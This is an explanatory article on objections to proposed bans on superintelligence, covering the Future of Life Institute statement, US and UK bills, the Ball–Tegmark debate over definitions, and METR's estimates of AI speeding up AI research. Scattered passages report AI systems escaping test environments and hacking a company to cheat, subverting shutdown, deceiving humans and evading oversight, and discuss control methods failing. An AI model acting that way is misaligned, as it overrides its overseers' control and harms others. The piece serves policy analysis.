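# Objections to Conditional Bans on Superintelligence Development

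## What the proposed bans say and who opposes them

A conditional ban on superintelligence would prohibit its development until certain conditions are met. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, but many leading AI companies say they aim to build one. Since October 2025, scientists, public figures and legislators have called for a ban. Developers, investors, officials and policy analysts have objected, on grounds ranging from legal drafting to rivalry with China.

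### The statement of October 2025

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. In a single sentence, the signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in". A short preamble defines superintelligence and lists the signers' worries, which range from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction. The statement aims to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

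The signers include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, both from the American right, also signed. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* also lists Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among the signers and calls the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

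The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on the day of the launch. The count later passed 50,000 and then 71,000, with the 71,000 including 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The most recent figure is 134,015, from a list of open letters that the institute published in March 2026 or later.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, places the wording of the 2025 statement between that of two earlier texts. In March 2023 the same institute published a letter demanding an immediate pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Two months later the Center for AI Safety issued a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI,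 Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed that sentence, which committed them to no particular policy. The 2025 statement is more prescriptive than the sentence because it names something to prohibit, but it is narrower than the pause letter, since its signers do not ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI.

The call has no legal force, names no authority to enforce it and sets no penalty. Supporters disagree on what to call it. In a comment that The Daily Beast printed, Russell denied that it was a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. But the text contains the word "prohibition", and a legislator acting on it would have to decide exactly what to prohibit.

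### Two bills and two narrower plans

Legislators in Washington and London made that attempt in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S.5493) on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would bar any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines more broadly than the statement does. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans to the department before development and get its approval before public release, according to Allison Mollenkamp's Roll Call article *AI ‘superintelligence’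 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The sponsors present the bill as a way to make companies keep their promises. In an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they recall that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to halt or pause work if it advanced beyond their safeguards, and they accuse all three of doing nothing meaningful to follow through. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), said the bill was unlikely to pass under Republican control, and no committee action has been reported since. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The White House appears not to have responded directly to the bill. President Trump has generally resisted calls for more government oversight, and in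 the week the bill was unveiled he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

The British proposal is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented it on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. ControlAI's draft, which predates the presentation, would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom, restrict its precursors (capabilities, resources and research aims that could lead to it), and oblige the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide treaty. Sobel regards the domestic ban as a start. In an article for PoliticsHome, he urged the government to treat superintelligence as a national security priority and to put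 AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) reports that the government declined to back the bill because it did not consider it the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Patricia Figueiredo, 2026) adds that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. The government objected more to the bill than to the concern behind it. The technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, had already accepted in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously".

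The Commons had set the bill's second reading, its first proper debate, for 13 November, and there is no report that it has advanced. Its chances were poor from the start because Parliament gives bills from individual members so little time that they very rarely become law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety. The report is not about Sobel's bill, but its discussion of gaps in British safeguards includes a section on the "power to stop".

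Casar has also begun to discuss a narrower ban. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" on X. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems in repeated rounds. A day earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), quotes an interview released on 11 November in which Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the new Congress and thought that some Republicans might support it. The bill has no text yet. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill.

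Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had announced his own plan in late September. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes it as a wider package of AI regulation that includes a temporary ban on recursive AI. Both Casar and Khanna have moved from prohibiting superintelligence itself to prohibiting a way of developing it.

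### Permanent and conditional

Accounts of these proposals often conflate two kinds of ban. The statement's signers want a prohibition that ends when scientists agree and the public consents. The US bill's ban has no such end point. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces a post on X in which Sanders asked for an "immediate PAUSE on advanced AI development, and a permanent BAN on superintelligence". Only the pause is temporary, and it ends when a regulator has rules in place, regardless of what scientists or voters then think of superintelligence. ControlAI's draft also has no expiry date or provision for lifting the ban.

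A later Congress or Parliament can repeal a "permanent" statutory ban, but only with a new majority. Under the statement's formula, agreement among scientists and public support are supposed to be enough to lift the ban.

At least one opponent does not prefer a conditional ban to a permanent one. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, attacked the statement as soon as it appeared. In the exchange that thezvi records, Ball said he would have "remained silent" had the signers declared that no one should ever build superintelligence. He objected to a ban that lasts until someone shows the technology to be safe, because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had supposed the condition was meant to win over people like Ball.

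### The parts of a ban

A ban has the same six parts whether it is one sentence or forty-two sections long. These are the target it names, the trigger (the fact about a system or an activity that brings the prohibition into effect), the persons it binds, the means by which others verify compliance, the penalty, and the conditions for lifting it. The three texts specify these parts very differently, and the statement omits half of them.

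| Part | Statement on Superintelligence | US bill | UK bill (ControlAI's draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | AI that could seriously damage national security by disabling or evading the state |
| Trigger | Development | Development or deployment of such a system, or of one with a listed precursor trait | Intent to develop such a system, or recklessness about the risk; automated AI research |
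| Persons bound | Unstated | Any person or entity | Anyone acting in the UK |
| Verification | None | A federal department monitors frontier systems | Registers of computing capacity; inspections |
| Penalty | None | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution for companies | Up to life in prison; fines tied to turnover |
| Lifting conditions | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | None for the ban; new federal rules end the pause | None |

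Most of the objections concern one of these parts. Critics of the target argue that nobody can define superintelligence precisely enough for a court to apply the definition. Critics of the trigger argue that a ban that starts at superintelligence starts after the danger does. Others fear that heavy penalties and vague terms would have a chilling effect, in which people abandon lawful and useful work in case a prosecutor reads the law broadly. Some critics think no technology could meet the lifting conditions, so a conditional ban would be permanent in practice. Critics also argue that if nobody can verify compliance, those who cheat will gain an advantage over those who comply.

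Two objections concern who a ban would bind. A ban that one country adopts alone would leave China free to build superintelligence, and a ban that only scrupulous companies obey would leave the others to build it. Two other objections would apply however well a ban was drafted: that superintelligence is too far off to need a law yet, and that signing a call for a ban requires no sacrifice from the signer and changes nothing.

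### The objectors

Some of the people who make these arguments disagree with one another more sharply than with the ban's supporters.

Developers are the most divided. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has long maintained that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-minded laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to others. This is not an objection to regulation, and the Associated Press report lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk as industry leaders whose views on oversight put them at odds with Trump. Casar told reporters that some people in the industry object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Some industry employees endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe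 Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself.

Accelerationists think that faster technological progress, including in AI, is the best thing for humanity, and they consider delay itself a harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expressed this view in a 2023 manifesto, arguing that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

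Trump is the most prominent of the national-security voices. In the same week in September, he said "Whoever wins superintelligence wins" and added that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there. He was speaking generally, not replying to Sanders and Casar, but anyone who accepts his remark has a reason to reject a ban that binds only Americans.

Sceptics about the technology doubt that superintelligence is near, or that it is a useful idea at all. Sriram Krishnan, who was advising the White House on AI when the statement came out, called it a "Stop AI" letter, although he had also said he did not expect even human-level general AI soon. Mowshowitz saw a tension between these remarks, because if Krishnan is right about the timing, a ban on superintelligence would barely affect AI development for years.

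Free-market critics start from a general objection to banning things in advance. In the libertarian magazine Reason, for example, Schlangen objects that the US bill outlaws systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they have done.

Some people who consider superintelligence dangerous have still declined to support particular proposals to restrict AI development. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group called the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking the danger seriously, but he declined to endorse their ban and asked for "a more measured approach". He wants a deal between Trump and Xi Jinping that each side can enforce and verify. Mowshowitz, who thinks that superintelligence built under present conditions would probably kill everyone, refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought it deeply flawed, but he signed the 2025 statement.

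## Whether a ban can say what it prohibits

Ball also argued that nobody could turn the 2025 statement into law without outlawing AI that people want. He made this argument in a November 2025 debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Liron Shapira published the debate as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* on the podcast Doom Debates.

### Ball's argument

Ball finds both the ban and superintelligence itself "quite nebulous". He reasons that governments control aircraft and medicines by passing laws, so a ban on superintelligence would also have to be a law, and that law would have to define superintelligence. He argues that any plausible definition would cover many beneficial systems. The early steps are hard to dispute when a bill carries prison sentences, since American courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it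 forbids. The argument depends on the last step, that no workable definition separates dangerous systems from beneficial ones.

To support that step, Ball described an imaginary system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and made a century of progress in some sciences in a decade or less. It also speeds up AI research and is better than anyone at legal reasoning and coding. He guessed that such a system would exist by roughly 2030 without posing the dangers Tegmark fears, and he thought a ban would probably prohibit it.

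He also predicted that legislators would in practice count forward from the models they knew. With GPT-5 as the current model, they would allow GPT-6 and then decide that GPT-7 was "too scary". They would base the line on public anxiety about a product, regardless of its capabilities.

Ball told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years, but he thinks the word lacks a clear shared meaning. He was a main author of America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 strategy, and he told Tegmark that the plan avoids the terms "superintelligence" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level in all areas) because its many authors could not be sure they meant the same thing by them. Tegmark complained that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had made superintelligence sound like something to do with Meta's glasses,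 and Ball suspected that Sam Altman was also stretching the word when he predicted superintelligence within about three years.

Ball thinks the concept of superintelligence was useful when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, but is now too imprecise to use in legislation. He borrows a comparison from Dario Amodei, in which a traveller setting out for Chicago needs only the name of the city, but near the end of the drive needs a street and a house number.

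### Three definitions

A definition that compares AI with people has to specify how many tasks count, which people the machine must beat, and by how much. The Future of Life Institute set all three thresholds high in the statement's preamble, which requires a system to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A system that was better than every living mathematician at mathematics but worse than a competent office manager at running an office would not clearly qualify. Tegmark traces the idea to Alan Turing and to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s about machines that improve themselves. He reads them as describing machines that do everything far better than people, including AI research and building robot factories, and so no longer need people.

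The US bill sets a much lower threshold. In Sanders and Casar's summary, a system is superintelligent if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system therefore doesn't have to outperform humans, or match them in every domain, and "human" might mean an expert or an average adult. A separate danger test covers AI that could disempower humanity, including AI able to overthrow the US government. Meeting either test is enough.

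Other accounts of the bill describe a different threshold. The Associated Press received the bill before other media, and its report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), gives the first test as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence" and adds a class with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". The difference between matching and exceeding human ability matters in a law that carries 20 years in prison. A model that equals a good professional at many tasks but beats the best at few would be illegal if the threshold is matching, and perhaps legal if it is exceeding.

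ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* defines superintelligence by whether it could seriously damage national security by disabling or evading the state, rather than by how it compares with people. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI similarly described superintelligence to California Insider as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight" and upset international stability. The group's campaign statement says that specialised AI for science and medicine is good for growth and public services, and a definition based on danger is an attempt to keep such AI outside the ban.

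An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, combines the two approaches. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes superintelligence under the bill as AI that can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. This definition is narrower than that of Sanders and Casar because it requires all of these traits, while theirs requires only one. The 2025 bill would set up a federal testing programme, so a developer whose model the government wrongly classed as superintelligent would face more scrutiny rather than a prison sentence for building it.

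### Ball's system under each definition

Much of the system Ball imagined already exists in December 2026. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, writes most of the code at the leading companies, and does a growing share of their research, but it has not compressed a century of scientific progress into a much shorter time.

The statement's definition would probably not cover the finished system. Ball listed mathematics, several sciences, law and programming, which fall far short of essentially all cognitive tasks. He asked how such a model could fail to be superintelligent, but then conceded that it would not be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, which is close to the statement's. His example is therefore a weak objection to the definition. A defender of Ball could answer that "essentially all" is open to interpretation and that a system that speeds up AI research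 would soon gain the abilities it lacks. But it would then be a different system, and the signers would want the ban to cover it.

His example succeeds completely against the US bill. The imagined system exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, so Sanders and Casar would ban it whether or not it threatened anyone. The Associated Press's stricter wording would hardly change that.

The bill may reach products already on sale. On the day the sponsors announced it, OpenAI released Astra, a model in its GPT-6 series. Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. By most definitions, that means matching people across a wide range of cognitive work, which is close to the bill's first test. Ball had guessed that legislators would allow GPT-6 and block GPT-7. Under the summary's wording, they might block models a generation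 sooner, though because the text sets a low threshold and not, as he predicted, because one model frightened them.

The sponsors almost certainly did not mean this. If the best current models already count as superintelligence, the new federal agency would have to supervise their destruction, and the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI would apply to almost nothing. A court would probably look for a narrower reading under which both parts of the bill have an effect. Congress would be safer writing that reading into the text, by counting a system as superintelligence only if it outperforms experts and does so in most domains.

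Daniel Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, read the bill broadly. He said that "banning advances in artificial intelligence" would be a profound mistake, and he pointed to medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). "Banning advances" is a fair description of the bill's first test combined with its pause, though it would be a poor description of the 2025 statement.

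Ball stipulated that his system is harmless, and if it is, the British draft would not cover it. But the draft's definition depends on what a system could do, and a program that writes code better than any human could presumably also break into computers better than any human. Ball's own account of how he changed his mind makes his stipulation harder to accept. In the longer transcript of the debate, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he recalls opposing SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks, partly because he doubted that the next models would be dangerous. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Its results rose sharply in mathematics, biology and cyber tasks together, and Ball came to support a narrower successor bill, SB 53. If those abilities tend to rise together, a system that can solve all of mathematics but has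 no dangerous skills may be hard to build. Ball could still reply that the UK draft covers only systems capable of something close to defeating a state, which is far harder than helping a criminal write malware.

The table compares his system with three others: AlphaFold, a protein-folding program that Tegmark cites as a superhuman tool nobody needs to fear; Astra; and a hypothetical system that is brilliant at hacking and deception but mediocre at everything else.

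| System | Statement | US bill, performance test | US bill, danger test | UK draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Astra | Allowed | Arguably banned | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Ball's system | Probably allowed | Banned | Depends on its hacking ability | Depends on its hacking ability |
| A hacker that could paralyse a government | Allowed | Probably allowed | Banned | Banned |

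The last row counts against the statement, because a definition that requires superiority at nearly everything excludes a system that is superior at only some tasks, even if that system could bring down a state.

### Proving danger in advance

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a September 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, a lawyer who writes there as Katalina supports a ban but objects to definitions based on danger, such as a prohibition on whatever could lead to human extinction. A rule that refers only to the final harm cannot apply until the harm has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. While Ball fears that a vague law would cover too much, Katalina fears that it would cover too little, because company lawyers would look for grey areas and advise their clients on how to get as close as possible to what is prohibited. She compares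 this to multinationals that avoid most of their tax without breaking the law.

Her model is nuclear arms control. The treaties rely on quantities that an inspector can check, rather than prohibiting "whatever weapons might end humanity". Examples are 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. She suggests thresholds for an AI's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources at scale or deceive people systematically, though only as illustrations.

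Part of her criticism does not apply to the two bills of 2026. She expected a ban to resemble the European Union's AI Act, which punishes companies mainly with fines and leaves them free to develop the systems it bars from the market. Both bills cover development and include prison sentences. The UK draft also refers to what a system could do, so it can apply before any harm occurs. Because intent to build such a system is enough, prosecutors could use a company's own announcements as evidence, at least until companies changed what they announced.

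Proof remains a problem because AI has no unit of measurement comparable to the weight of plutonium. Tegmark helped write a paper that scores models against a definition of AGI. He said it put GPT-4 at 27% of the way there and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory among the large gaps. Such a score makes "human-level" less subjective, but it does not measure whether a model could evade a government. A legislature would also still have to choose the score at which prison sentences apply.

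### Safety standards in place of a definition

Tegmark's main answer to Ball was that the law need not define superintelligence. Legislators would list the harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. Before releasing a powerful system, a company would have to persuade independent experts that the system would not cause those harms. The experts would work for an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Requirements would be stricter for systems that could plausibly do more harm, just as they are stricter for opioids than for vitamins. Translation software would pass easily, while a company with a very powerful model would have to show that it could control the model.

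Tegmark illustrated this with thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A rule against medicines that cause missing limbs would have been foolish, he said, because the next drug might damage the kidneys. Regulators instead require trials and examine whatever side effects appear. Tegmark was wrong to say that thalidomide had more than 100,000 American victims. The FDA never approved it for morning sickness, and most of the thousands of children it injured lived elsewhere. The actual history supports his argument better, because the FDA's reviewer held the drug back over thin evidence of safety, without needing to know what it would do to a foetus.

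Ball replied that Tegmark was now describing "a licensing regime" and not a ban. Tegmark agreed that he had in mind something like the rules for other technologies. Near the end, Ball fairly remarked that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. But Tegmark's licensing regime is closer to a ban than Ball allowed. Tegmark expects that nobody could yet make a safety case for superintelligence, and he would be content to wait 20 years for one. A licence that no applicant can obtain works as a prohibition until the science improves, which is roughly what the statement asks for. The difference is that a ban has to define the category of systems it prohibits, while a licensing authority can judge each system on evidence.

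A licensing law still needs a definition, because somebody must decide which systems require a licence. Tegmark's phrase, a system that "plausible experts think could cause harm", is vaguer than anything in the bills. But a licensing law can use a rougher definition than a ban can, because mistakes do less harm. If the agency wrongly sends a translation program for review, the program's maker loses time, whereas a mistake about what a ban covers can make a harmless program illegal and put its maker in prison.

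Ball also objected that aviation regulators do not ask a manufacturer to prove that an aircraft will never crash. They ask for positive statements about its parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, and he could not see what the equivalent statements would be for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered with the example of nuclear power. By his account, a company must calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years before it may start building. The example shows that a law can set a target and leave the method to industry, but reactor engineers can calculate failure rates from well-understood parts, which AI lacks. Tegmark and three students tried a calculation for one popular method of controlling superintelligence, and in their most optimistic scenario the method failed 92% of the time. He takes this as a reason to withhold permission.

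Ball also expected a regulator with such a broad subject to take on ever more concerns. He imagined a law under which the Supreme Court voted in public on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He would not support that law, but its results would not worry him, because he expected the justices to clear a beneficial GPT-7 unanimously. He thought a panel of union representatives and other interested parties, however, might block the same model because it displaced workers.

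This is a large concession, because if judges can sensibly answer a question about takeover, a narrow law is possible without a perfect definition of superintelligence. Ball distrusts the politics that would widen it. The record on such widening is mixed. The first test in the US bill has the kind of broad wording he feared, but California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the law that followed a year later was, in Ball's words, "somewhat more tailored".

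### Vague on purpose

Tegmark defended the statement's loose wording as "not a bug, but a feature", and compared it to the origins of laws against child pornography. An opponent could have asked early campaigners whether a child was someone under 16 or under 18, and what exactly counted as pornography. He argued that people first broadly agreed it should be illegal, which created the political will for experts to work out the details. Tegmark said that a law cannot just rely on people knowing it when they see it, and Ball interrupted to say that it can.

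The comparison with child pornography laws shows that a one-sentence appeal can have value even if it could not serve as a statute. It gives less reason to think that the statute itself could be drafted well. The people who drafted those laws had real cases to work from and disagreed about the borderline ones. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and the leading companies are already working on borderline systems, so a drafting error there would affect the industry's most valuable products.

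Some signers accept that the drafting will be hard. According to thezvi, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed although he would have written a different statement. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, also signed, but he dislikes the idea of an FDA for AI. In his introduction to the debate, he said that reliance on that analogy supported Ball's point that the statement would be hard to turn into effective policy. He still thought a race to superintelligence was a bad idea.

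Loose wording hides a disagreement that better drafting cannot fix, which is why superintelligence should be banned. Tegmark spoke to many of the first signers and found that their reasons differed. Mike Mullen, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, worried mainly about loss of control, because it would threaten national security whether the government fell to a foreign power or to a machine. People as politically far apart as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders worried that superintelligence would leave workers living on handouts. Religious leaders saw it as an affront to human dignity. These fears call for different definitions. The British wording addresses Mullen's because it covers only systems that could defeat the state. But a system that only matched people at most kinds of work could take their jobs without ever endangering a government, and stopping it would require a test as broad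 as the one in the US bill. Legislators who share Sanders's fear may therefore want the breadth that Ball considers a mistake.

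## Whether a ban that starts at superintelligence starts too late

Even if a legislature defines superintelligence well, a ban that applies only to finished systems cannot take effect until somebody has built one. Some of the ban's own supporters think that would be too late. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel wrote that if developers use anything like today's methods, "nobody will control it once it exists". Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the 2025 statement, similarly argued in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, that if someone developed superintelligence tomorrow, "we would have no means of controlling it". For both men this is a reason to start the ban early, but an opponent can use the same premise to dismiss a late ban as pointless.

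The statement and both bills also prohibit development, so a company that announced a project to build superintelligence would be in breach from the first day. But most frontier models come from a general effort to improve on the last model, and a developer cannot know in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. If the company has not stated its aim, a prosecutor may have little evidence until the model exists. The threat of prison might still make executives cautious, but only if they thought the run could produce superintelligence and that somebody would find out.

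### From training run to court order

If a company trains a superintelligent model, its staff may need weeks of testing to realise that it is superintelligent. In the meantime, they can use it internally, out of public view. Companies already do this with ordinary models. For example, a chart of Anthropic's code output in the company's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release.

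Outside testing comes next, but it may not happen. Browne points out that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, can examine frontier models only when companies volunteer them. A regulator then has to learn of the result, establish that the model meets the legal definition and order the company to stop, and the company can challenge the order in court. Harm can occur before any of this. Sobel recalls that OpenAI systems under test escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked the AI start-up Hugging Face for information that would help them cheat.

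Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months and that a regulator takes *L* months to discover a system. If the developer keeps working during that time, its newest system will be 2^(*L/d*) times as capable as the one discovered. With a doubling time of four months and a delay of nine months, it will be about 4.8 times as capable.

Capability has no agreed unit, but METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete reliably. Its researchers timed human experts on a set of tasks to find each task's length in working hours, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), the length of tasks that agents could reliably complete had been doubling about every seven months, but by April 2026 it was doubling every three to four months.

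| Delay before discovery | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 16 |

At the current pace, a regulator has three or four months to find a system before its developer has one that can handle tasks twice as long. That is very little time for a government, although a model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. The trend may also be hard to follow from here. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

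How much the factor matters depends on whether Sobel is right about control. If he is, even one superintelligent system is too many, and discovering it on the day it appears would not help. If the first such system is manageable, the delay matters more, because the danger would come from successors that the company built while the regulator was investigating the original.

Nobody has measured *L* for superintelligence, but a recent review of much weaker systems gives an example of a delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published this opinion on 5 November, and METR's task length would have roughly doubled in those almost four months.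 Anthropic had invited METR in and given it non-public data, so a regulator facing an uncooperative company would probably take longer.

### How far AI already speeds up AI research

The formula treats the doubling time as fixed, but that time shrinks if AI speeds up AI research. Halving it from four months to two would raise the factor for a nine-month delay from 4.8 to about 23, so a late trigger looks much worse if research is accelerating.

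METR looked for such an acceleration at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models free for the work.

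METR reported that progress had doubled in speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic was progressing at a rate of roughly two earlier years per year. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

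When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means progress would have run at 1.2 times the old rate without the additional help from AI, rather than twice the old rate, so that help made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic had given a similar assessment in its August risk report. According to Benzinga (2026), the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and it had become less confident in this judgment because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its tests. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although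 researchers at the company described "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of the evaluation team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

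In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, so the rise is more informative than the exact share. Its figures for code are weaker evidence. Its engineers each produced eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

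The acceleration was also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz, who followed the debate over METR's findings, pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a reader who knew only the public models could argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump with Mythos. Unreleased models rule out that explanation. He was surprised that so many specialists, including people at METR, had not expected the result. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. If full-time researchers missed a change of this size, a regulator who watched only released products would probably have missed it too.

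### Triggers before superintelligence

Both bills try to solve the timing problem by restricting precursors as well as superintelligence itself. The US bill prohibits systems by their traits. As Schlangen describes the text in Reason, a precursor characteristic is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. Deployment includes use inside the company, so the ban would cover models used internally before they go on sale.

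The first trait on the list is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call lists three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The new federal department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life, which should also shorten the delay before discovery.

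ControlAI's draft of the UK bill divides precursors into resources, skills and accelerants.

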